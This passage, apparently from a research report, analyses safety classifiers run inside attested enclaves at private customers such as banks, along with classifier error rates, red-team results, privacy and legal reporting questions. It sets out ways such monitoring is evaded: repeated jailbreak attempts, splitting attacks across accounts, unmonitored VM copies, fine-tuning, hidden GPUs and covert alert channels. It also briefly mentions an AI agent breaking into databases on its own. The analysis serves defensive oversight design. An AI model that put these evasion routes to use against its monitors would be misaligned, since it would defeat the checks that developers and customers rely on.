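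Smaller images would give attackers less to exploit. NEAR AI's model server included administrator functions that outside users never needed, and the auditors of WhatsApp's system found unnecessary network connections and hardware ports. Removing such parts also gives reviewers less to read, but removal is difficult for a provider that relies on a large open-source model server.

Phala plans to limit where its enclaves can send data, which would make it harder for a malicious script to send secrets out. It describes this as longer-term work. It also plans to check that a GPU is in confidential mode when the machine starts.

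The most ambitious remedy is formal verification, which goes beyond auditing code for mistakes. It proves mathematically that a program can never do certain things, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Kang's project, Confine, applies this to zero data retention in two prototypes. Attestation then shows that the enclave is running the program the proof covers.

The first prototype, Verity, runs Qwen3-0.6B, which has only about 600 million parameters. A model stores intermediate results while it writes an answer, and a service could mistakenly reuse that memory for another user. One patient's medical record could then affect that user's answer, even though the program had read only memory it was allowed to read. Kang and colleagues prove that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it is sent back over the encrypted connection of the user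 who asked.

The second prototype, Bastion, proves properties of an existing program, llama2.c, with a 7-billion-parameter model layout. The proof covers the compiled file that the machine runs, so nobody has to rewrite the program or trust the compiler to preserve its behaviour. It shows that the program cannot create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one private channel, which would rule out saving prompts in a hidden file.

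Both prototypes are much simpler than a commercial service that spreads a large model over many GPUs, and extending their proofs to such a service would probably take a lot of work. A developer also needs proof that no answer can leave the enclave before the classifier has checked it. Neither prototype proves this, though the same methods might. Monitoring across requests would be harder to support, because it relies on stored prompts and Bastion's proof rules out saving them to a file.

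## What does an attested safety classifier leave unproven?

If the chips are sound, the measurement covers every relevant setting, and the bank's server sends every request through the developer's safety classifier, the developer knows that the classifier runs but not how often its verdicts are right.

### How many cases does the classifier miss?

Jin and colleagues, whose prototype proves that a guardrail ran, also tested the guardrail, a small open classifier called Llama Guard 3, on examples from ToxicChat. It caught 54% of the unsafe cases (its recall), and 59% of its alarms were correct (its precision).

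Such a classifier would catch 54 of every 100 unsafe exchanges and miss 46, and 41 of every 100 alarms it raised would be false. The 46 missed exchanges would still come with valid proof that the classifier had checked them.

Precision also depends on how common unsafe exchanges are. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 11% of the safe examples, and the published figures together imply that roughly 23% of the test examples were unsafe. A bank's traffic is presumably much cleaner. If a share $p$ of exchanges is unsafe, then

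$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of safe exchanges that the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose 100 in a million exchanges are unsafe. With Llama Guard's error rates, the classifier would catch 54 of the unsafe exchanges and raise about 110,000 false alarms, too many for any security team to review. Only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

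Developers now have much better classifiers. Anthropic's 2025 system, Constitutional Classifiers, refused 0.38% of real traffic and used 23% more computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that flagged 0.05%, or 500 requests in a million. Even if every flag were a mistake, it would raise about 1/220 as many false alarms as Llama Guard would in the example above. The comparison is rough, because the newer system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the two classifiers saw different traffic.

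The newer system is also cheaper, because a very simple classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The simple classifier, called a linear probe, reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. After each token $t$ it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the model's internal activity at that point, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of harm. The model has already computed $\psi_t$, so the probe adds almost no work. In an enclave it might add more, as the much heavier recording tool in Tinfoil's test of GLM-5.1 did.

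Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack their classifiers. They counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about such weapons.

| Version | Test queries | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
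| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The final system, which adds the probe, did best. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, experts outside the paid programme broke the two-stage version with a lot of effort and automated tools.

These results are far better than Llama Guard's, but they don't include a recall figure. Nobody knows how many harmful requests in real traffic went undetected. A developer that received no alarms from the bank for a month couldn't tell whether there had been no misuse or someone had evaded the classifier.

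The classifier may be a weaker safeguard than the attestation. *Beyond Training* rates output filtering as inadequate against five of its twelve kinds of opponent, and enclave attestation as inadequate against only one.

### Should the classifier be public?

Before a bank lets a safety classifier read its contracts, it wants to know what the classifier does with them, and the surest way to find out is to read the code. But if the developer publishes the whole classifier, anyone can run a copy privately and try disguised requests until one gets through. The developer would see only that final request, which the deployed classifier would approve.

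Jin and colleagues' proof works only with an open-source guardrail, so they accept the risk that a dishonest operator could learn to fool it. They warn that such an operator could then show users a valid proof alongside harmful advice. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and regard as best practice. This would probably raise the general standard of guardrails, but attackers can study the best ones too.

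Another option is to publish the code that handles the text but keep the classifier's weights secret. Gloria Z doubts that auditors can judge a system with important parts hidden, but suggests that secret weights may matter less because they are only numbers used in a public calculation.

Anthropic's classifiers are partly open in this sense. The paper describes their design in some detail, but Anthropic built them from its own models, whose weights are not public. The paid attackers could only send queries, so the attackers' results don't show how well the classifiers would resist someone who had the weights.

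Secrecy also offers less protection on an air-gapped machine. The attackers needed about 114,000 queries for each high-risk weakness in the two-stage version. A developer would probably notice that many queries on a connected service, but a customer with an air-gapped machine could make them undetected.

Trusted outsiders can also examine a classifier without publishing it. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. A bank would have to rely on the assessors' judgement, and would need evidence that the classifier on its own server was the one they had examined. An enclave audit like the one Schnabl and colleagues built could provide that evidence by tying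 a test score to the classifier's hash. The score would still measure performance only against the attacks in the test, and attackers would keep looking for new ones.

### Which patterns does a single request not show?

Some attackers simply try again, as in best-of-N jailbreaking. If each variation of the prompt has a chance $q$ of getting past the classifier, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

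$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A classifier that stops 99% of attempts ($q$ = 1%) has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. Real variations resemble one another, so the true figure could be quite different.

This kind of attack is fairly easy to notice over time, because hundreds of blocked requests from one account in an evening are suspicious in themselves. The system only has to count each account's blocked requests and doesn't need to store any text.

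A break-in divided into ordinary-looking questions is much harder to detect. None of the questions sets off the classifier, so the count stays at zero. To connect them, the system has to store what each one was about, either as text or as a summary. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia on this problem. Gogia thinks this is feasible, since security teams have long worked with indicators derived from data instead of the data itself, but regards verification as the hard part.

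How much the system has to remember depends on how widely the attacker spreads the work:

| Where the pattern lies | What the system has to remember | Difficulty in a private deployment |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The conversation so far | Small, since the model needs it anyway |
| One user's conversations over several weeks | Text or summaries, filed by user | The records must survive a restart, and the host controls the disk |
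| Several accounts at one company | The same records, plus details that link the accounts | The software depends on the customer's information about who is who |
| Several companies | Records or indicators that someone can compare across companies | No single customer's enclave has them |

Attestation helps only a little with stored records. A server with 30 days of history and a server with none can have the same measurement, because the measurement covers the software but not its saved data. Encryption would stop the bank from reading or changing the records, but the bank could delete them or restore last month's copy. The enclave would need a reliable way to recognise the latest version, such as a running count kept somewhere the bank can't alter.

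Comparison across companies is harder still. An intruder with stolen passwords at five firms could ask each firm's model for a different step of an attack. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives a category and a severity from each customer, so it could notice five similar alarms in a week, but it would have nothing to compare if none of the steps set off an alarm. Anthropic might not even see the alarms, since it says its flags go to each customer. The intruder could also use a different developer's model for the most suspicious step.

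### Could another copy run without the classifier?

An attestation report describes one virtual machine. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in plans to monitor a whole data centre, because the host can start a second virtual machine with a different model or without any monitoring. The two are isolated from each other, so the first cannot detect the second, and the first machine's report remains valid.

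Key release closes most of this gap for a developer with secret weights. The bank can start as many virtual machines as it likes, but only approved software can decrypt the weights, and every copy of that software also runs the classifier. The developer therefore has to watch only the places where its weights can be decrypted, not all the bank's computers.

This works only if the developer applies the rule to every copy. If it has also given the weights to a cloud company under an ordinary contract, attestation at the bank doesn't cover that copy. The approved software also has to restrict fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on its own examples. *Beyond Training* warns that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model, though controls outside the model can survive. A separate text classifier would keep working, but a probe might become less accurate because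 fine-tuning would change the internal activity it was trained to read.

Open-weight models fall outside this arrangement because there is no key to withhold. A bank with hardware like that in Tinfoil's test could run GLM-5.1 without a classifier. *Beyond Training* bases its ratings on what commercial providers offer and treats such deployments as a limit on those ratings. It also cites an argument that capable open-weight models make controlling AI through a few cloud companies partly obsolete.

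An attacker could use the monitored model for the harmless-looking steps and an open one for the rest. How much the classifier then prevents depends on whether the monitored model can do something important that the open one can't. The most capable models probably can, at least for a while, which is also when developers care most about monitoring.

A government checking a treaty would have a harder task than a developer, because it would have to account for all the computing power in a data centre. Gloria Z gives the example of 10,000 GPUs that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second. If the operator hid 1% of them, the hidden GPUs could carry out $10^{24}$ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty.

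Inspectors could compare the data centre's power use and network traffic with the work its operator declares, or rerun a random sample of that work. They could also demand a calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if the declared weights are already in its memory. Counters inside the chips would give more detail, but NVIDIA's confidential mode turns many of them off. Gloria Z lists checking a data centre's work against what its operator declares among the problems that have no settled design.

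### How fast can the developer replace the classifier?

Classifiers become less effective as attackers learn to get around them. Cunningham and colleagues redesigned theirs after finding two types of attack that could evade the previous version. A developer that runs its own servers can install a replacement everywhere at once, but in a private deployment, the customer has to approve the new measurement first. Until then, the outdated classifier keeps running and still passes attestation.

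Careful review by the customer makes the delay longer. If the bank's auditors need three weeks to review each release, a known weakness stays unfixed for those three weeks. The bank could instead approve the surrounding code once and let the developer change the classifier's weights at any time. Updates would be much faster, but the bank would be running a classifier that nobody on its side had examined.

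Gloria Z expects people to neglect updates and ignore key revocations if the procedures are cumbersome, and an attacker in Gloria Z's place would look for those lapses first. A developer can withhold keys from old versions, but this could stop the bank's work on the day of an urgent update.

The developer also has less data for improving the classifier. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Pogorelec reports, Anthropic does not use customers' stored conversations to train its models or its classifiers. Banks presumably insist on this, but it means that when the classifier misses an attack at one bank, Anthropic can't use that attack to protect other banks unless the first bank notices and reports it. The developer has to rely on its own testers and on customers whose traffic it can see. If criminals attack banks in ways they don't attack anyone else, the classifier may stay weak against those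 attacks.

### Who clears the false alarms?

In a private deployment, only the customer's staff can read a flagged conversation and clear a false alarm. Suppose a large bank sends a million requests a day and the classifier flags 0.05% of them. If each of the 500 flags takes five minutes to review, the bank needs about 42 hours of staff time every day.

That rate comes from a classifier for weapons of mass destruction, a subject that rarely comes up in a bank. A classifier for cyberattacks would probably flag a bank's requests more often, because its security staff ask about software weaknesses as part of their job.

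The developer would have trouble checking whether its alarms were right. Cunningham and colleagues got their figure of 0.05% by having the system score real traffic without blocking anything. An enclave could report the same kind of total without revealing any text. But if the number of alarms at the bank doubled, the developer couldn't tell from the total whether someone was attacking the bank or its security team had begun a new round of tests. If the developer raised the blocking threshold to reduce complaints, it wouldn't know how many real cases it had started to miss.

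### Investigating with only a signal

Gogia also warned, according to CBINEWS, that zero data retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer. A bank can investigate a stolen password itself, but it is harder to investigate a group that attacks five banks, because each bank has only part of the evidence and the developer has at most five short labels. Someone would have to persuade the banks to share what they know.

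If the bank's own management is under suspicion, the developer has to ask that same management for the evidence. The bank could call the alert a false alarm or claim that it no longer has the conversation. Attestation helps somewhat if the enclave has signed a hash of the flagged exchange, as Jin and colleagues' prototype does for each answer. The developer could then check that any text the bank handed over was what the classifier had flagged, but it couldn't force the bank to provide the text.

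A developer that gets no answer has to decide whether to suspend the account based on the label alone. For a severe alert about biological weapons, it would probably be right to suspend, even at the risk of punishing an innocent customer. An alert about hacking is a weaker basis for suspension because ordinary security work sets off the same classifier.

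## Does monitoring inside an enclave keep customer data confidential?

A safety classifier in an enclave reads every prompt and alerts someone outside to some of them. Privacy advocates already doubt that enclaves protect text as well as encrypted messaging does. Monitoring gives them another reason to object, because it deliberately lets some information out.

### Enclaves and end-to-end encryption

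The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, raised the first of these doubts about messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) start from end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants' devices decrypt a conversation and helps provide "mathematical guarantees" that the company running the app cannot read the messages. They worry less about AI features that run entirely on the phone than about those that need a company's server, and they question whether an enclave on that server solves the privacy problem.

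According to *AI Assistants*, an article on AI in encrypted messaging, homomorphic encryption would keep a prompt as confidential as end-to-end encryption does, but it is too slow for AI models. With an enclave, confidentiality instead depends on trusting hardware protections to keep out the machine's owner.

The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, has also warned that AI threatens the confidentiality of encrypted messages, in an article that criticises Meta's Private Processing. In a blog post about the article, *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, its author describes confidential cloud computing as "built on shaky foundations", especially against an opponent as powerful as Meta itself. The author advises anyone who wants AI in a chat to run it locally. The attacks on Intel and AMD chips support this criticism, as do the flaws Trail of Bits found in Meta's system before launch, though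 Meta has fixed the most serious of those flaws.

Much of the argument also applies to a bank. It has to trust the same chips, and the people described in its prompts may never have agreed to have their information used this way. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Side Chat, a planned WhatsApp feature that will let a user privately ask Meta's AI about an ongoing conversation. The other participants' messages could then end up in an enclave. A bank's clients are in a similar position when an analyst gives their files to a model.

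In another respect, the comparison with messaging is unfair to enclaves, because a model has to read a contract to summarise it, whereas a company can deliver a message without reading it. If a bank would otherwise use a server whose host can read everything, an enclave is an improvement even though it falls short of end-to-end encryption. Unlike WhatsApp users, the bank also has lawyers and a negotiated contract.

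Running the model locally doesn't fully answer the objection to monitoring, because some information still leaves the bank if the developer requires a classifier that reports back. In its demands on encrypted messaging, EFF opposes "automatic leakage through AI features" and wants users to have an accessible way to disable AI access. A bank couldn't turn off a classifier that the developer makes a condition of using the model.

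### What does a signal without content reveal?

Alerts can reveal confidential information even if they contain none of the customer's text. Suppose the developer receives a high-severity "cyberattack" alert from the bank at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, then forty more before dawn. The developer might guess that the bank's security team is dealing with a break-in, which the bank may not yet have disclosed to its regulator or shareholders. Similarly, a rise in biology alerts from a drug company could point to a new research programme.

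These guesses may be wrong, since ordinary security work triggers the same classifier. A false alarm reveals less about what the customer is actually doing, but it still links the customer's name to "biological weapons" in the developer's records.

Consumer services can reduce this problem by hiding who sent a request, but this is difficult. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Trail of Bits found that Meta's server could have identified users by giving each one a different encryption key. Apple publishes its keys in a public log to prevent this. A developer that has to suspend misused accounts can't offer business customers the same anonymity.

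More detailed categories reveal more. "Cyberattack" covers a great deal of security work, while "attack on a payment system" would show which of the bank's systems its staff were asking about. The number of possible reports also sets a limit on how much information the software could send. With $C$ categories and $S$ levels of severity, $n$ reports can carry at most

$$n \log_2 (C \times S)$$

bits, not counting their timing. Ten reports a day with five categories and no severity carry at most 23 bits, about three characters of ordinary text. With 16 categories, 16 levels of severity and 500 reports a day, the limit is 4,000 bits, enough for a short paragraph.

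A classifier that works as described would not use this capacity to send out text, so the limit matters mainly when the customer can't inspect the software that chooses the category. Other fields need checking too. The verdict in difflabai's proposal includes an identification number, which could carry more information than the category if the software could choose the number.

The developer could ask for a monthly total instead of immediate reports. This would hide the bank's trouble on Sunday, but the developer would learn of a stolen password weeks too late to suspend the account.

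### Who can widen the criteria?

The categories of messages that a provider can review may change after a customer accepts them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes OpenAI's plan to let a small team of reviewers see only "serious misuse and critical risks". Its author asks, if a provider can see messages that match certain criteria, "what stops them from expanding that criteria?" The author doubts that anyone can balance privacy with such exceptions.

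OpenAI's later design for business customers is stricter, but Safety Retention still lets OpenAI bring back human review for a particular customer. Anthropic's 30-day rule overrode terms that customers had already negotiated. Both cases show that a developer's terms can change while a customer depends on its models, though neither involved an enclave.

People other than safety staff could also push to widen the criteria. A government could ask for a category on political extremism, or a developer could add one for customers that use its model to train a competing model.

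Supporters of attestation have a good reply to this. If the policy file is part of the measured software, as in difflabai's proposal, the bank can see a new category or a lower threshold and refuse to send prompts. An ordinary server gives the bank no such warning. How well the reply works depends on what the developer changes:

| Change | Does the measurement change? | Can the customer see that reporting has widened? |
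|---|---|---|
| A new category in a public policy file | Yes | Yes, by reading the file |
| A lower reporting threshold in the same file | Yes | Yes, by reading the file |
| New weights for a secret classifier | Yes, if the measurement covers them | Not from the measurement, but perhaps from later alerts |
| A setting that the software reads after measurement | No | No |
| A new use for signals the developer already receives | No | No |

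The reply is much weaker if the classifier is secret. The bank can see that the weights have changed, but not whether the new weights recognise more malware or have begun to flag legal advice on sanctions. Public code around the classifier would still help, because it could restrict the output to a fixed list of categories. The developer could then change which prompts trigger a report, but could not add the client's name to the report.

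Customers receive full alerts under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which gives them another check. A bank's staff might notice that ordinary memos had started to trigger reports after an update, but by then those reports would already have been sent.

Frequent updates make a deliberate change easier to miss. If the classifier changes every week, the bank will get used to approving new measurements. Even careful reviewers can miss a flaw, as happened in the reviews of Venice's code that Miller describes. Separate hashes for the policy and the classifier would shorten each review but would not help anyone judge secret weights.

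The measurement also has to include the list of categories. Otherwise, the developer could change the list without being noticed, through the kind of gap that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system.

Even a visible change may be hard to refuse. If the developer withdraws the decryption key for the old version, the bank has to accept the new criteria or stop using the model. The large banks that negotiated with Anthropic might be able to resist, but a small company probably couldn't.

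### Which reports does the law require?

difflabai's proposal sends reports of the most confident detections to an authority, encrypted so that the provider can't read them. It calls them mandatory disclosures and lists a legal basis for each. Only the one for child sexual abuse material is a statute that imposes a duty to report.

| Type of risk | Recipient | Legal basis in the proposal | What the law provides |
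|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | 18 USC 2258A | A duty to report after gaining actual knowledge, but no duty to search |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | FBI | "Imminent threat exception" | Permission to disclose in an emergency, if this means the exception in 18 USC 2702 |
| Cyberattack | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | "Critical infrastructure protection" | The proposal names no statute |

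PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, an unofficial copy of the current law, requires a provider to report child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining "actual knowledge" of it. Under the official U.S. Code (2022), this section doesn't require providers to monitor their users. The maximum fine for a first failure to report is now $850,000 for the largest providers, according to PolicyRisk, compared with $150,000 in the 2022 edition.

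This duty explains why OpenAI reports suspected images even under zero data retention, but scanning for them is OpenAI's own choice. Probably few customers would oppose it.

An enclave makes this duty harder to apply. If a classifier flags an image that nobody at the company can open, it is unclear whether the company has "actual knowledge". A report also counts as a request to preserve the reported content for a year, which is hard to reconcile with difflabai's rule that content never leaves the enclave. The hash in its report could identify a known image but wouldn't let an investigator examine a new one.

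The emergency exception is a poor basis for an automatic report. Under the U.S. Code (2010), a provider may disclose a communication to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702* shows that the exception is still in force. In difflabai's proposal, software makes the decision and the provider can't read the report, so it is hard to see who would hold the good-faith belief. A classifier could also assign a 99.9% probability that a prompt concerns a nerve agent when the user is writing a novel and nobody is in danger.

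Encrypting the report keeps the customer's secrets from the provider's staff. The measured policy includes the authority's details, so a customer could notice if the provider added another agency. But the proposal lists only US authorities, and a European bank might well refuse to let its software report to the FBI.

### What could a court obtain?

A developer that stores conversations may have to hand them over in a lawsuit. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in the New York Times' copyright suit. One of the clearest advantages of monitoring inside an enclave over keeping logs is that a court can't obtain text from a developer that never holds it.

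The developer still holds the safety signals, and a court could presumably order it to produce them. US law may protect these signals less than it protects prompts. The same statute restricts disclosure of what people write, but lets a provider give other records about a customer "to any person other than a governmental entity", in the wording of the 2010 U.S. Code. If a safety signal counts as such a record, this law wouldn't stop a developer from passing it to another company, so the customer would need a contract that forbids this. It is also unclear how a law written for communications and storage services applies to a model on a bank's own machine.

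A court can order the customer to produce text held in the customer's own storage. The bank would at least know about the order and could contest it. *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* discusses a legal privilege, favoured by Sam Altman, that would protect conversations with an AI much as the law protects those with a doctor or lawyer. The privilege could cover the bank's own copy, which no enclave can protect from a valid court order.

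### Would public counts help?

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* proposes that private services verifiably report how often they use their exceptions. Companies already publish transparency reports on government requests, but outsiders have to trust the figures. An enclave could sign the count of exceptions. A sudden rise after an update would suggest that the criteria had widened, even if the classifier was secret. A real wave of attacks could also raise the count.

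There is a limited legal precedent. Each year the US Attorney General has to tell two committees of Congress the number of accounts from which the Department of Justice received voluntary emergency disclosures. A report to the FBI would count because the FBI is part of that department, but one to CISA would not.

The signed count of log entries in difflabai's proposal could be a starting point. But the project's description doesn't mention separate totals for each category or for reports to authorities. A customer would need those totals to notice a change in either. Detailed counts can also expose a customer. If a developer had only three private deployments, one of them at a drug company, and published a count showing one biological weapons report, people could guess that the report came from the drug company.

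### Improvement, conditional bargain or surveillance?

People who compare monitoring in an enclave with stored logs tend to see a real gain in confidentiality. Tetali, who works on this technology at OpenAI and so has an interest in it, argues that it gives "stronger, auditable guarantees than from policy alone". The 20 million chats support this view, as do the thefts of prompts that HD Moore's study uncovered at AI providers. A developer with 30 days of stored text could also search it later for something it hadn't originally thought to look for, whereas a signal contains only what the criteria covered when the software sent it.

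The gain is smaller if the system keeps past conversations to find patterns, because new criteria could then apply to those conversations too. Gogia, the analyst quoted by CBINEWS, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much original content an investigation needs and who should hold it, rather than about privacy versus surveillance.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* comes closest to the view that monitoring is acceptable only with public criteria and published counts. It accepts that private services may need exceptions for safety, but urges researchers to challenge privacy claims if companies use the exceptions routinely. Audit evidence favours this position over unconditional trust, since outsiders found serious flaws in Meta's system and at Venice. The same evidence shows that publishing the criteria achieves little unless someone has the time and skill to check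 them.

The most critical view comes from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal. In an interview reported in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026), Marlinspike called AI companies' monitoring "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history". Marlinspike was criticizing the current practice of scoring everything users do and sending the worst cases to human reviewers. An enclave could remove the reviewers, but the scoring would remain. Whether that still counts as surveillance depends largely on whether the harm comes from software reading the text or from people learning what it contains.

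Marlinspike would monitor the models instead, using narrow models that each look for one kind of bad behaviour. This could help with an AI agent that breaks into databases on its own. It seems less useful against a criminal with a stolen password, because the model may be doing what the user asked. Marlinspike may be willing to accept that limitation, since the summary of his Conversations with Tyler interview, *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)*, mentions a belief that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect.

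The same summary mentions Marlinspike's tentative case for surveillance based on consent. A bank can consent to a classifier when it signs the contract, and may want one to catch intruders. Its employees and clients usually have no say in that contract, even though the prompts may be about them.
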